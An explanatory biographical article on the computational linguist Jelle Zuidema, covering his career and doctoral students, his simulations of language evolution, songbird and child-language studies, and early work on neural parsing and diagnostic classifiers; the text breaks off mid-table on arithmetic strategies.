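# Willem (Jelle) Zuidema: from language evolution to interpreting neural language models

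## Career, PhD students and current role

Willem Zuidema, who goes by Jelle, is an associate professor at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) of the University of Amsterdam. He works on natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), explainable AI and models of human cognition. For his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, he used mathematics and computer simulation to study how human language could have evolved. Since 2016, much of his work has been on what neural networks learn about language, beginning with the diagnostic classifier, or probe, a small model that extracts a chosen piece of information from a network's internal numbers.

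Throughout his career, Zuidema has studied roughly the same question with changing kinds of evidence. He asks how phrases come to be nested inside other phrases, and what sort of learner can pick that up. He has looked for answers in simulated populations, songbirds, transcripts of children's speech and trained networks. His career is interesting largely for the question of how far these kinds of evidence bear on one another.

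### Nested phrases and neural networks

Sentences have hierarchical structure, meaning that phrases nest within other phrases. In "the dog that chased the cats is tired", the verb is singular because it agrees with "dog", even though "cats" is closer. Word order alone would give no reason to choose "is" over "are".

A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that can build such nested phrases. For example, a grammar might have the two rules S → aSb and S → ab. Applying the first rule to S gives aSb, and applying it again gives aaSbb. The second rule then turns this into aaabbb. The first a pairs with the last b, the second a with the second-to-last b, and so on inwards. "Context-free" means that a rule can replace S regardless of the symbols on either side of it.

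A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by weighted connections, and it contains no such rules. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit until the outputs come close to the desired ones. At each step, the network holds an internal list of numbers called its hidden state. A language model is trained to predict words, or parts of words, from the surrounding or preceding text. Many of the language models in Zuidema's earlier studies were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence step by step and use gates to control what is kept in memory. Current language models are transformers, in which each position in the text draws on other positions through attention, a calculation of how much weight to give each one.

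Jaap Jumelet, one of Zuidema's doctoral students, explained in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) that older systems represented grammar explicitly, often as parse trees, whereas a neural language model learns it without explicit supervision and represents it only implicitly. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network represents and how it arrives at its output. When Jumelet entered the area, around 2018, it was a small niche, and the models he worked with were over a thousand times smaller than ChatGPT.

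### From Utrecht to Amsterdam

Zuidema's doctoral thesis, *The Major Transitions in the Evolution of Language* (2005), reports that the work for its seven chapters took place at six institutes in five cities and four countries. The thesis used verbal reasoning, mathematical modelling and computer simulation. Zuidema began working with experiments and corpora later.

The first of the six institutes was the theoretical biology group at Utrecht University, where Paulien Hogeweg supervised his master's research. He credits her with teaching him about biology, modelling and the ethics of research, and their work together led to the thesis's chapter on hierarchical phrase structure. In 2000 he worked at the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris, where he began working with Gert Westermann on what became the chapter on compositional semantics, or how an expression gets its meaning from its parts.

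Later in 2000 he moved to the Artificial Intelligence Lab of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where he stayed until 2002. His doctoral research was already under way there, before he went to Edinburgh. One chapter of his thesis, on how languages build many words out of a few meaningless sounds, grew out of work with Bart de Boer that began on a train from Switzerland to Brussels. He does not explain in the acknowledgements why he had to leave Brussels, but money was part of the trouble. He described himself in the summer of 2002 as "an artificial intelligence student heading for financial disaster".

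He found three supervisors in Edinburgh, and the acknowledgements give each a distinct part:

- Simon Kirby was the principal supervisor. He had told Zuidema as early as 1999 that Edinburgh was the right place for his doctorate. He let him carry on with the research from Brussels but pushed him, at crucial moments, towards topics he had neglected.
- Jim Hurford was the first of the three whom Zuidema approached when the Brussels position was failing. Zuidema thanks him for his support at a time when the move was still far from certain, and for his originality and knowledge.
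- Nick Barton, a mathematical biologist, received an email from Zuidema about a fellowship in quantitative genetics whose deadline had already passed. He responded helpfully anyway. Zuidema credits him with making him read the classic literature of evolutionary biology, which became the second chapter, and with making his ideas more precise, formal and testable.

Between 2002 and 2004 Zuidema belonged to Edinburgh's Language Evolution and Computation Research Unit and its Institute of Cell, Animal and Population Biology, where a Marie Curie fellowship from the European Commission funded him.

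Zuidema joined the ILLC in Amsterdam in 2004, before he had finished his doctorate, though short biographies can suggest otherwise. His thesis is dated August 2005 and lists the ILLC as the last of its six institutes. He announced it on the LINGUIST List, a mailing list for linguists, in December 2005, writing from an Amsterdam address.

Zuidema then held one more post, in the Behavioural Biology group at Leiden University, in 2007 and 2008. He kept his tie to Amsterdam while there; the Brussels Institute for Advanced Studies (BrIAS) states in *Willem Zuidema* that he has belonged to the ILLC's language-processing group continuously since 2004. At Leiden he began working on animal experiments, and in 2009 he published a study of songbirds with the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate and two others.

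*Willem Zuidema*, his speaker biography on the conference-recording site Underline, also lists a Veni, a Dutch grant for researchers who recently finished their doctorate, and a fellowship from Language in Interaction, a national research consortium. From April to June 2017 he was at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS) with a group working on artificial and iterated language learning. In iterated learning, each learner learns from the output of a previous learner. NIAS's *Models of Artificial and Iterated Language Learning* lists him as an assistant professor at the time, so he became an associate professor later.

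### PhD students

A Dutch doctorate has at least one promotor, who is formally responsible for it, and usually a copromotor. Universities long allowed only full professors to be promotors, so the title is weak evidence of who supervised a student week to week. Zuidema's early students are examples of this. The entry *G. Borensztajn, 1966* in the Album Academicum, the University of Amsterdam's register of doctorates, lists Rens Bod and Yde Venema as promotors and Zuidema as copromotor. Phong Le's doctorate in 2016 had the same arrangement, with Bod as promotor and Zuidema as copromotor, but Zuidema calls Le "my PhD student" in the University of Amsterdam's *Phong Le's PhD defense*.

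Zuidema's formal role in PhD supervision changed with Dieuwke Hupkes. The title page of Hupkes's thesis, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (2020), lists him as the first of two promotors, and he has been a promotor for each of his later PhD students. The most recent is Oskar van der Wal, whose April 2026 defence appears in the University of Amsterdam notice *Het meten en mitigeren van bias in taalmodellen* ("Measuring and mitigating bias in language models", 2026).

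| Student | Defence | Subject | Zuidema's role | Co-supervisors | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gideon Borensztajn | 14 December 2011 | A neural basis for structure in language | Copromotor | Rens Bod, Yde Venema (promotors) | Album Academicum |
| Federico Sangati | 12 January 2012 | Taking apart and regenerating syntactic trees | Copromotor | Rens Bod (promotor) | Album Academicum |
| Phong Le | 3 June 2016 | Neural representations of whole sentences | Copromotor | Rens Bod (promotor) | Album Academicum |
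| Raquel Garrido Alhama | 29 November 2017 | Models of artificial language learning | Copromotor | Carel ten Cate, Leiden (promotor) | Album Academicum |
| Dieuwke Hupkes | 17 June 2020 | Hierarchy and interpretability in neural language processing | Promotor | Rens Bod (promotor) | Hupkes, title page |
| Samira Abnar | 24 April 2023 | Built-in biases that help networks learn language | Promotor | Wilker Aziz (copromotor) | Album Academicum |
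| Bas Cornelissen | 23 February 2024 | Measuring modes, motifs and melodies in music | Promotor | Henkjan Honing, Ashley Burgoyne (copromotors) | Album Academicum |
| Jaap Jumelet | 10 December 2024 | Grammatical structure in language models | Promotor | Raquel Fernández (copromotor) | Jumelet, title page |
| Oskar van der Wal | 29 April 2026 | Measuring and reducing bias in language models | Promotor | Katrin Schulz (copromotor) | University of Amsterdam |

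ILLC and the university describe the supervisors' roles differently for two students in the table. ILLC's *29 November 2017, PhD defense, Raquel G. Alhama* (2017) lists Zuidema as Alhama's supervisor and Remko Scha as copromotor. ILLC's *News and Events* (2026) lists both Schulz and Zuidema as van der Wal's promotors. The table follows the university's version in both cases, but the sources agree that Zuidema supervised both students.

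Three more PhD candidates were working with him when last listed. ILLC's *People*, the membership list of Zuidema's lab, includes Marianne de Heer Kloots, who studies human speech perception and neural speech models under Zuidema and Fernández, and Angela van Sprang, who works on interpretability with Erman Acar and Zuidema. The third, Charlotte Pouw, studies interpretability methods for text and audio, with Afra Alishahi of Tilburg University as her second supervisor, according to InDeep, the research consortium that employs her. None of the three seems to have defended as of early December 2026, but the membership list is not fully reliable, since it still includes van der Wal as a candidate.

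Members of the lab were not necessarily Zuidema's PhD students. Lisa Beinborn joined with a doctorate from Darmstadt. Peter Dekker wrote his master's thesis at the lab, then went to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel for his PhD. Marieke Woensdregt, another former member, became a doctoral student in Edinburgh. Acar and Ana Lucic are assistant professors. Hosein Mohebbi published four pieces with Zuidema in 2023 and 2024 but is not on the lab's list of members.

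The subjects in the table follow Zuidema's interests fairly closely, from grammar and parsing to deep learning and then interpretability, with music as a side topic. The University of Amsterdam's page *Dr. W.H. (Jelle) Zuidema* lists prizes for two of the collaborations. His work with Alhama won a best-article award from *Psychonomic Bulletin & Review* in 2019, and his work with Cornelissen and Burgoyne won an award for interdisciplinary research at a music-information conference in 2020.

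Acknowledgements are usually polite and so are weak evidence about supervision, but Hupkes describes a specific episode in hers. She had come from physics, could barely program, and decided to drop Zuidema's course when she got stuck on the second assignment. He called her into his office, told her he would be sorry to see her go, and excused her from the assignment. Hupkes also thanks him for the freedom to develop her own ideas, even when that was not in his interest. She later discussed a paper on grammatical agreement in a course Jumelet took as a master's student. He asked to work with her, she and Zuidema guided his final year, and he stayed for a doctorate. Jumelet thanks Zuidema for encouraging him to take on difficult topics that reviewers did not always like.

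### Current role and the InDeep consortium

Zuidema gives his title as associate professor in Natural Language Processing, Explainable AI and Cognitive Modelling. He directs the Cognition, Language and Computation lab, teaches in the master's programmes in Artificial Intelligence and in Brain and Cognitive Sciences, and coordinates the latter's cognitive science track. His staff page still described the post this way in August 2026, and there is no sign that he has moved since. ILLC's *Dr Jelle Zuidema* lists Natural Language Processing and Digital Humanities as his main unit at the institute and Language and Music Cognition as his second. His university profile lists no outside positions.

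In 2025 he was a Senior Fellow at BrIAS in Brussels, the city he had left in 2002. BrIAS describes his latest work as being on the mechanistic interpretability of speech models, "concept bottlenecks" and the societal impact of AI. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to trace a network's output to the internal parts that produce it. A concept bottleneck forces a network to pass its information through concepts a person can name.

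His largest organisational role is leading InDeep ("Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Text and Sound"). The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funds the project with 2 million euros from the 2019 round of its National Research Agenda programme. InDeep has nine principal investigators at five universities: Amsterdam, Tilburg, Groningen, Radboud University in Nijmegen and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Its ten non-university partners include the telecoms company KPN, the consultancy Deloitte, the music service Chordify and the applied-research organisation TNO.

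The project addresses a practical problem: researchers have many techniques for explaining what a network does, but it is often unclear which technique helps whom. Radboud University's *InDeep* describes the core aim as working out which classes of application need which techniques, across text, speech and music. The consortium divides its test cases into "justification" and "augmentation" tasks. In justification tasks, an interpretability technique should give users meaningful feedback on a system's output, for example when they search legal or medical documents. In augmentation tasks, it should help developers improve the system's performance by bringing in expert knowledge or models from outside deep learning. Both are harder tests than producing a plausible explanation of a network, because someone has to be able to use the result.

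InDeep was still active in 2026. In December 2025 its members taught a masterclass on interpreting large language models at Deloitte in Amsterdam. According to InDeep, Gabriele Sarti earned the consortium's first doctorate, at Groningen, and at the accompanying workshop Zuidema spoke on the mechanistic interpretability of transformers that process time series. On the day of van der Wal's defence in April 2026, Zuidema chaired a panel at a workshop on bias in AI that InDeep supported. AmsterdamNLP's programme, *Workshop Measuring and mitigating bias in AI*, lists van der Wal under both the University of Amsterdam and the European Union's AI Office.

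## Simulations, songbirds and children's speech: his work on how language is learned and evolved

Children learn the grammar of their language quickly, mostly by listening to other people talk. Noam Chomsky and many later linguists have argued that listening is not enough, because many different grammars fit the sentences a child hears. To settle on the right one, they argue, a child must already know something about grammar. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and the innate knowledge is called Universal Grammar. In the version popular around 2000, Universal Grammar fixes most of syntax in advance, and experience only sets about 30 parameters.

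In *How the Poverty of the Stimulus Solves the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2002), Zuidema responded to two mathematical results that seemed to support this argument. He did the work at the AI lab in Brussels and published it at NIPS, a machine learning conference. He accepted the mathematics of both results but disputed an assumption people made in applying it.

### Gold's proof and the coherence threshold

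In 1967, Mark Gold asked when a learner is guaranteed to find the right grammar eventually. In his setting, the learner receives an endless series of sentences, all of them correct, and succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses the right grammar. Gold proved that no single method can do this for every context-free grammar, because the sentences received so far could always come from either an infinite language or a finite one that contains them all. Natural languages seem to be at least as complex as context-free ones, so many linguists concluded that children must start with a much smaller set of candidate grammars.

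Martin Nowak, Natalia Komarova and Partha Niyogi reached a similar conclusion in 2001 with a model of a whole population. Their model has a fixed number of possible grammars. Each child acquires its parent's grammar correctly with probability *q*, and individuals who communicate well have more offspring. If *q* is below a certain value, the "coherence threshold", learning errors outweigh selection and all grammars end up equally common. Above it, one grammar dominates. The number of sentences a child must hear for *q* to exceed the threshold grows in proportion to the number of possible grammars. Children hear a limited number of sentences, so Nowak and his colleagues concluded that Universal Grammar must allow only a few grammars.

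Zuidema pointed out that both arguments treat every possible grammar as equally likely to be the one the child has to learn. But the child's parents learned language as children in much the same way, so any grammar that such learners can't pick up would have disappeared before the child was born.

### A learner in three steps

To test this idea, Zuidema wrote a simple program that learns context-free grammars from strings of letters. The strings have no meanings. The program works in three steps:

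- **Incorporation:** it adds a rule for each new string, so that the grammar generates that string whole.
- **Compression:** it looks for pieces that recur and replaces them with a new symbol, if this makes the grammar shorter. The grammar still generates the same strings.
- **Generalization:** it merges two symbols into one if this makes the grammar shorter still. The grammar can now generate strings that were not in the input.

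Given the strings abcd, abcabcd and abcabcabcd, the program produces these grammars:

| Step | Rules | Size in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | S → abcd, S → abcabcd, S → abcabcabcd | 24 |
| Compression | S → Yd, S → Xd, S → Xabcd, X → YY, Y → abc | 19 |
| Generalization | S → Xd, S → Xabcd, X → XX, X → abc | 16 |

After the compression step, X stands for abcabc and Y for abc. Merging them gives the rule X → XX, which allows abc to repeat any number of times. The final grammar therefore generates abcabcabcabcd, a string the program never received.

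This may or may not be correct. If the original language consisted of just the three strings, the program would get it wrong every time. There are many languages it can never learn, as Gold's proof requires.

### Chains of learners

Zuidema then arranged copies of the program in a chain, using the iterated learning method that Simon Kirby and Jim Hurford had developed. The first agent built its grammar from random strings over four letters. Each later agent (the "child") learned from 30 sentences generated by the agent before it (the "parent"). Each language had to contain at least 20 different strings, and if it had fewer, the program added random ones.

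At first the strings have no pattern, so a child can only memorise them. But some will share a piece by chance. If the strings include dcac, bcac, caac and daac, the program makes "ac" a unit. If it has also made "b" a unit elsewhere, it may merge the two, and the language then gains dcb, bcb, cab and dab. The next child receives more regular input and can work out some strings that were not in its sample. A regular string can therefore reach the next generation without being among the 30 sentences, unlike an irregular one.

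Over 20 generations, the rate of successful communication between child and parent rose from 0.65 to 1.0, averaged over two runs, and the number of rules in the grammar fell. Kirby and Henry Brighton had already found similar effects with other kinds of grammar. Zuidema instead used context-free grammars, so his result was directly relevant to the usual reading of Gold's proof.

He also ran a harder version to compare with Nowak's model, with 20 agents per generation, longer strings and 100 sample sentences per child. Agents who communicated better had more offspring. For a long time the children learned little beyond the strings they had received. They succeeded in about 70% of exchanges with their parents and 15% of those with their peers, according to the fuller account in his doctoral thesis. Around generation 70, success with parents suddenly rose to about 90%, and success with peers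 to between 30% and 70%. The learning program and the number of sentences had not changed, so the improvement had to come from changes in the languages.

Zuidema estimated that the agents had more than 10^500 possible languages to choose from, far more than Nowak's calculation allows. Nowak and his colleagues had assumed that no learner could do better than one that remembers every sentence and then picks at random among the grammars that fit, which is true only if all the grammars are equally likely. A learner with a bias can do better once the languages around it have come to match its bias. Zuidema admitted that he had not shown this directly, because there were too many languages to run Nowak's ideal learner on the same task.

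One could object that this is still a form of Universal Grammar, since learning succeeds only because the set of languages is restricted. Zuidema agreed about the restriction, but he argued that it results from repeated learning instead of being there from the start, so that "the ancestors' poverty is the solution for the child's." He also saw it as a matter of degree, with some grammars easier to learn than others.

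This is a good answer to people who infer an innate grammar directly from Gold's proof, but a weaker answer to nativism in general. The program's preference for short grammars is itself innate, in the sense that Zuidema built it in, and a model with only one learning procedure can't explain where such a preference comes from.

Another problem is that the agents' strings have no meanings. People need many sentences because they have many things to say, but the agents have no such need, so Zuidema had to impose the minimum of 20 strings by hand. Without it, the chain could end in a language with one sentence, which would be perfectly learnable but useless. The simulation is also a little less closely connected to Gold's work than it looks, because Zuidema capped the length of the strings. The agents therefore exchanged sentences from finite sets, and a learner that memorises everything can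 eventually master any finite language by Gold's standard. The simulation is best read as a counterexample to an inference, and it gives little reason to think that human languages became learnable in this way.

### The three transitions in the thesis

This model is the last of three in Zuidema's thesis, each about a major transition in the evolution of language: to combinatorial phonology (making words out of meaningless sounds), to compositional semantics and to hierarchical phrase structure.

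He wanted to know how each of these could have spread through a population when it was still rare. The first individuals to have it must benefit while the others still lack it, so showing that everyone would be better off with it isn't enough. This is a difficult condition for language to meet, because a new way of talking is of little use if nobody else understands it.

To model phonology, he represented each signal as a path through an abstract space of sounds and had a program make small random changes, keeping those that made the signals harder to confuse. In one run with nine signals, the best arrangement of stationary sounds gave an estimated 66% chance of correct recognition. When the signals could move, the program stretched some of them across the space, and the figure rose to 69%. Many of these paths began and ended in the same few regions, so five labels were enough to describe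 all nine signals. This combinatorial structure emerged even though the program selected only for resistance to noise. Zuidema also found that improved sets of signals could spread even when few individuals used them, because those individuals communicated more successfully with the existing population than its members did with one another.

The model of semantics was similar, but it added meanings and gave partial credit when a listener understood something close to the intended meaning. For example, a listener that mistakes a warning about one predator for a warning about another may still run for cover. The best vocabularies therefore used similar signals for similar meanings, which limited the damage from mishearing. Zuidema called this a rudimentary form of compositional semantics, though it is a long way from combining a noun and a verb into a sentence. In both models, he assumed but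 did not show that minds that exploited such patterns could evolve more easily once the patterns existed in the signals.

He had no comparable result for phrase structure, as he acknowledges in the thesis. His earlier simulations with Paulien Hogeweg had produced a paradox. New constructions died out because they caused confusion when speakers and hearers both gained from successful communication, but the agents stopped speaking when only hearers gained. The 2002 learning model didn't resolve this because it didn't compare different learning procedures.

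The model led Zuidema to distinguish between the languages a learner can represent, those it can learn, and those that remain after many generations of learning. The 2002 program can represent any context-free language, but it can't learn all of them, and a chain of learners settles on fewer still. Someone who observes only the remaining languages could easily mistake them for all the languages the learner can represent.

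The same point applies to arguments from design. If people's hearing fits the sounds of speech very well, evolution may have shaped hearing for speech, but languages may also have changed to suit human hearing. Zuidema made some signals in his model arbitrarily easier to recognise than others, and the resulting vocabularies reflected those differences. More recently, Poletiek, Hagoort and Bocanegra (2025) offered an explanation of this kind in *Recalling sequences from memory can explain the distribution of recursive structures*. They proposed that the way people recall sequences explains which center-embedded structures (phrases placed in the middle of other phrases) occur in natural languages.

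Zuidema allowed that some aspects of language may be innate. He thought that general-purpose learners would probably produce languages quite unlike human ones, and that natural selection may have shaped how children learn.

He was also sceptical of the neural networks that others offered as evidence against innate grammar. He argued that a network's designers choose its architecture and training settings, and that those choices could serve as innate knowledge. He also complained that the networks' average error in predicting the next word mixed easy cases with grammatically difficult ones, which left it unclear what the networks had learned. He later spent years studying what neural networks learn.

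### Monkeys and zebra finches

In 2004 Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser published an experiment that seemed to show how human and monkey grammar differ. They played sequences of syllables to people and to cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys. Some sequences alternated, as in abab, and others had a's followed by an equal number of b's, as in aabb. A finite-state grammar, which needs only a fixed amount of memory, can generate the alternating pattern at any length. The second pattern, written aⁿbⁿ, requires a context-free grammar if *n* has no limit, because generating it requires keeping count of the a's.

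People noticed violations of both patterns, but the tamarins that had heard the aⁿbⁿ sequences didn't notice when the pattern changed. Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins are limited to finite-state grammars.

Zuidema objected that the simpler pattern aⁿbᵐ, one or more a's followed by one or more b's, fits the same sequences. It covers aabb and aaabbb but excludes abab, and a finite-state grammar can generate it. If tamarins could learn finite-state patterns in general, they could have passed the test by learning this one. Their failure must therefore have some other cause, and it can't show that they can learn finite-state grammars but not context-free ones.

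The human results had a related weakness, because *n* was never more than 3 in the main experiment and people might have learned aⁿbᵐ or just a few short sequences. Fitch told Zuidema that further tests had ruled out aⁿbᵐ for the human participants, which supports the claim about humans but not the claim about tamarins.

Two years later, Timothy Gentner and colleagues reported that starlings could learn the aⁿbⁿ pattern. They used two types of sound from starling song, rattles and warbles, and tested the birds on new examples of both. But a bird might pass the test by recognising the overall sound of rattle-rattle-warble-warble, without using any rule about order.

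Van Heijningen, de Visser and colleagues (2009), in *Simple rules can explain discrimination of putative recursive syntactic structures*, tested this possibility with eight zebra finches in Leiden. Zuidema helped design the study and analyse the data. The researchers built four-part songs in the orders ABAB and AABB from natural elements of zebra finch song. A bird pecked one sensor to hear a song, then decided whether to peck a second. Pecking the second sensor after one type of song (ABAB for half the birds, AABB for the other half) brought food, and pecking it after the other type brought 15 seconds of darkness.

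All eight birds learned to tell the two orders apart. They could also do so with new examples of the same types of element, though some needed a few hundred trials. Then the researchers kept the orders but switched to types of element that a bird had not yet heard in the experiment. None of the birds could reliably tell the songs apart in the first 200 trials. Three managed it in the next 300, but two of these soon fell back to chance. The third, bird 574, kept it up, so it seems to have learned something about order that didn't depend on the particular sounds.

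The researchers next tried to find out what rules the birds were using. They played four birds, including 574, occasional test songs without reward or punishment. For 574, AABB was the rewarded order. The table compares its responses with two rules it could have been following.

| Song | Average responses per 30 songs | Fits AⁿBⁿ | Ends in BB |
|---|---:|---|---|
| AABB | 24.5 | Yes | Yes |
| AAABBB | 20.0 | Yes | Yes |
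| AAAABBBB | 21.0 | Yes | Yes |
| BBBB | 23.0 | No | Yes |
| BAAB | 9.5 | No | No |
| AAAB | 8.0 | No | No |
| AAAA | 8.0 | No | No |
| ABBA | 1.5 | No | No |
| ABAB | 1.0 | No | No |

A bird that had learned AⁿBⁿ should have ignored the song BBBB, but bird 574 responded to it about as often as to AABB. The best explanation is that it listened for BB at the end of the song. Of the other three birds, two seem to have listened for AA anywhere in the song and one for AA at the start.

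Van Heijningen and colleagues did not conclude that zebra finches are incapable of recursion, the nesting of a unit within another of the same kind. The birds could get the food by using an easy rule, so they had no reason to learn a complicated one. Only one of the eight birds showed signs of using a more abstract rule, so the study is also weak evidence that zebra finches in general can learn one.

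Its criticism of the earlier work is more persuasive. The starling study reported averages over birds, and if individual birds use different shortcuts, an average can make each shortcut look like a poor explanation. The data also didn't exclude a rule based on the start of the song. The researchers thought the human evidence had similar problems, and that nobody had yet convincingly shown any species using recursive rules in an artificial language task.

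Zuidema kept working with Carel ten Cate, the senior biologist on the study. With three others, they edited a journal collection on how children, animals and computer models learn grammatical structures. The collection included Levelt's *On Empirical Methodology, Constraints, and Hierarchy in Artificial Grammar Learning* (2019).

### Children's speech

Besides artificial songs and letter strings, Zuidema studied recordings of real children, with Gideon Borensztajn and Rens Bod. Some linguists think children have essentially adult grammar from the start, but limits on memory and attention hold back their speech. Others think children begin with fixed phrases and gradually replace parts of them with open slots, moving from particular questions to a general "Where's the X?".

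In *Children's Grammars Grow More Abstract with Age*, Borensztajn, Zuidema and Bod looked for this second kind of development in transcripts of three American children, Adam, Eve and Sarah. Eve's recordings run from the age of 18 months to 2 years and 3 months. Adam's and Sarah's start at 2 years and 3 months and end at about 4½ and 5, respectively. The researchers divided each child's speech into three periods. They presented the work at a conference in 2008 and published the journal version in 2009.

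Their program split each sentence into the pieces the child had most probably built it from. Roughly, if a combination of words turned up more often than its parts would predict, the program tended to treat it as a single unit. The researchers then measured how much of each multi-word unit was made up of open slots. In Adam's "where N go", for example, N stands for any noun, so one of the three positions is open.

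The average share of open slots rose from 0.13 to 0.30 for Adam, from 0.11 to 0.26 for Eve and from 0.14 to 0.31 for Sarah. Older children use longer sentences, which alone could have caused the rise, so the researchers compared sentences of equal length. The share still grew by 32% for Adam, 68% for Eve and 25% for Sarah, while the size of the units hardly changed.

This supports the view that children move gradually from fixed phrases to general patterns, though the evidence comes from only three children. The noun and verb categories came from an existing annotation of the transcripts, so the study can't show whether the children themselves had those categories. Borensztajn and colleagues conceded that children might know more grammar than they use, but argued that defenders of that view now had to show that it predicts the same pattern. Meylan and colleagues (2017), using a different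 statistical method, found partial support for the same progression. In several data sets, including unusually dense recordings of one child, children formed noun phrases with little flexibility at first and more later.

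## Building neural networks and reading their hidden states, 2008–2018

The study of Adam, Eve and Sarah did not explain how children arrive at categories such as noun and verb, and Zuidema and Borensztajn used neural networks to look for an explanation. In his online *Bio*, Zuidema dates their first work on neural parsing, in which a network works out a sentence's phrase structure, to 2008.

### Networks with grammar built in

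Programs that learn grammars, including the one Zuidema wrote in 2002, often merge two symbols into one category in a single step. *The hierarchical prediction network* (Borensztajn, Zuidema and Bod, 2009) describes a network in which categories form gradually. The network has one node for each word and further nodes for phrases. A phrase node has two or more slots in a fixed order, like the right-hand side of a rewriting rule. How well a word or phrase fits a slot depends on their positions in a shared space, and no slot is reserved for nouns or verbs. After parsing a sentence, the program moves each word a little towards the slot it filled. "Boy" and "girl" often fill the same slots, so they move closer together and eventually form something like a category of nouns.

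Phrases can fill slots too, and the network stores a pointer to whatever filled each slot, so in principle it can represent trees of any depth. Borensztajn and colleagues showed how to convert a context-free grammar into such a network. They also trained one on 800 sentences from a small artificial grammar with relative clauses. On 200 new sentences it found 86.4% of the phrases, and 86.4% of the phrases it proposed were correct.

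The training sentences came with brackets around the phrases, so the network had to learn which words and phrases can replace one another but did not have to learn where phrases begin and end. The pointers are also a large concession, because units in an ordinary neural network pass on only a level of activation. Borensztajn and colleagues admitted that their nodes had to store and transmit more than that.

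With Phong Le, Zuidema turned to recursive neural networks, which are closer to standard deep learning. A recursive network takes a parse tree from elsewhere and computes a list of numbers, or vector, for each phrase from the vectors of its parts. For a phrase *p* with parts *x* and *y*:

p = f(W₁x + W₂y + b)

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b. The function f is fixed and typically keeps the results within a limited range. The network applies the same formula at every node, from the words up to the whole sentence.

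Information therefore only moves up the tree. The vector for "the cats" depends on those two words and not on the sentence around them, so it cannot help predict what belongs at that place in the tree. Le and Zuidema (2014), in *The Inside-Outside Recursive Neural Network model for Dependency Parsing*, gave each node a second vector for its context. The network computes this "outer" vector from the top down, using the outer vector of the node above and the ordinary "inner" vector of the neighbouring phrase.

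They compared the network with a model that estimated probabilities by counting. The network could use everything generated so far, while the counting model could use only a few nearby words in the tree. Even with so little context, over half of the most detailed word combinations the counting model needed had occurred at most twice in the training data. The network's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options at each word, was 237, against 1,737 for the counting model. In a more practical test, an existing parser proposed nine trees for each sentence and the network helped to choose one. The share of sentences with a completely correct tree, ignoring labels, rose from 42.8% to 49.2%.

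Zuidema lists his 2014 work with Le as a pioneering contribution to masked language modelling, in which a model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. The work is similar in that an outer vector summarises everything around a word. But in the parsing experiment, the network predicted each word only from the parts of the tree it had already generated, which is closer to ordinary language modelling.

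Recursive networks have trouble with deep trees. During training, the correction signal shrinks as it travels down from the root, and information from the lowest words can get lost on the way up. LSTMs deal with the same problem in long sequences by using a memory cell. Le and Zuidema (2015), in *Compositional Distributional Semantics with Long Short Term Memory*, put a memory cell at every node of the tree. Each node adds up the memories of its children, and separate gates control how much each child contributes. The network could, for example, pass on the main clause and drop a subordinate one. On a standard test of sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive, it scored 48.0%, or 49.9% with better word vectors, which matched the best earlier system listed in the paper.

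Two other groups had the same idea at the same time, as Le and Zuidema noted. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), at Stanford, reached 51.0% on the same test in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*. Zhu, Sobhani and Guo (2015) reached 48.0% in *Long Short-Term Memory Over Tree Structures*. Zuidema places this second group in Montreal, but its members worked in Ottawa.

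Tai and colleagues also tried an LSTM that processed each sentence forwards and backwards without using the tree. It scored 49.1%, about two points below their best tree-shaped version, so a network evidently didn't need to be given a tree to do fairly well.

### His aims in 2016

In a January 2016 interview with Gisela Govaart, Zuidema said he worked in a "tiny little corner" of computational linguistics that still took some inspiration from linguists' work on hierarchical structure. Linguists and machine learning researchers each thought his group belonged to the other field, so it was "getting fire from both sides". He saw no conflict between statistics and grammar, because one can define probabilities over whole parse trees as well as over neighbouring words.

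Zuidema was most interested in how networks of neurons in the brain compute the meaning of a sentence. He was betting that the structure of language reveals something about how the brain is organised, though he admitted that this was risky and that many people thought it a waste of time. His interest grew out of a question from his student days about what makes human language unique. He hoped for a discovery like the double helix that would solve the puzzles, but acknowledged that people might laugh at him in 100 years.

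So he was interested in artificial networks mainly as a way to understand the brain. Interpretability does not come up in the interview. Hupkes's doctoral project began in 2015 with a similar aim. Hupkes planned to build a neurally plausible parser and gradually remove assumptions such as ready-made trees. But networks that read word by word already worked without such trees, and nobody could easily tell what they did instead.

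### How a network does arithmetic

In *Diagnostic Classifiers*, Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) studied this question with arithmetic instead of English. Arithmetic has nested phrases, but each has an exact meaning, its value. This drastically simplifies language, and Zuidema had defended this kind of simplification to Govaart, arguing that everyone can see where a model simplifies. A longer version, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema), came out in 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2018.

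The expressions contained whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets. The researchers trained networks on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers and tested them on expressions with up to nine. Recursive networks, which were given each expression's tree structure, learned to compare the values of two expressions. Six of the eight networks got 98% to 99% right, and the other two learned nothing. The recursive networks' vectors had only two dimensions, so the researchers could plot every step of the calculation.

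The more interesting network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. It read each expression one symbol at a time, brackets included, and gave its value at the end. It did this well, even for lengths that were not in its training data, though its errors grew as the expressions got longer. Its hidden state had 15 numbers, too many to plot. Looking at them one by one gave a few hints but nothing conclusive. For example, one number changed sharply when the network had to switch from adding to subtracting.

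The researchers therefore started from two ways a person might do the task. With the recursive strategy, one sets aside the outer calculation when a bracket opens, works out the bracket and then combines the two. With the cumulative strategy, one adds or subtracts each number immediately and remembers which sign applies. For 8 − (5 − 2), the two strategies hold these values:

| Last symbol read | Cumulative | Recursive |
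|---|---:|---:|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Opening bracket | 8 | 0, with 8 set aside |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
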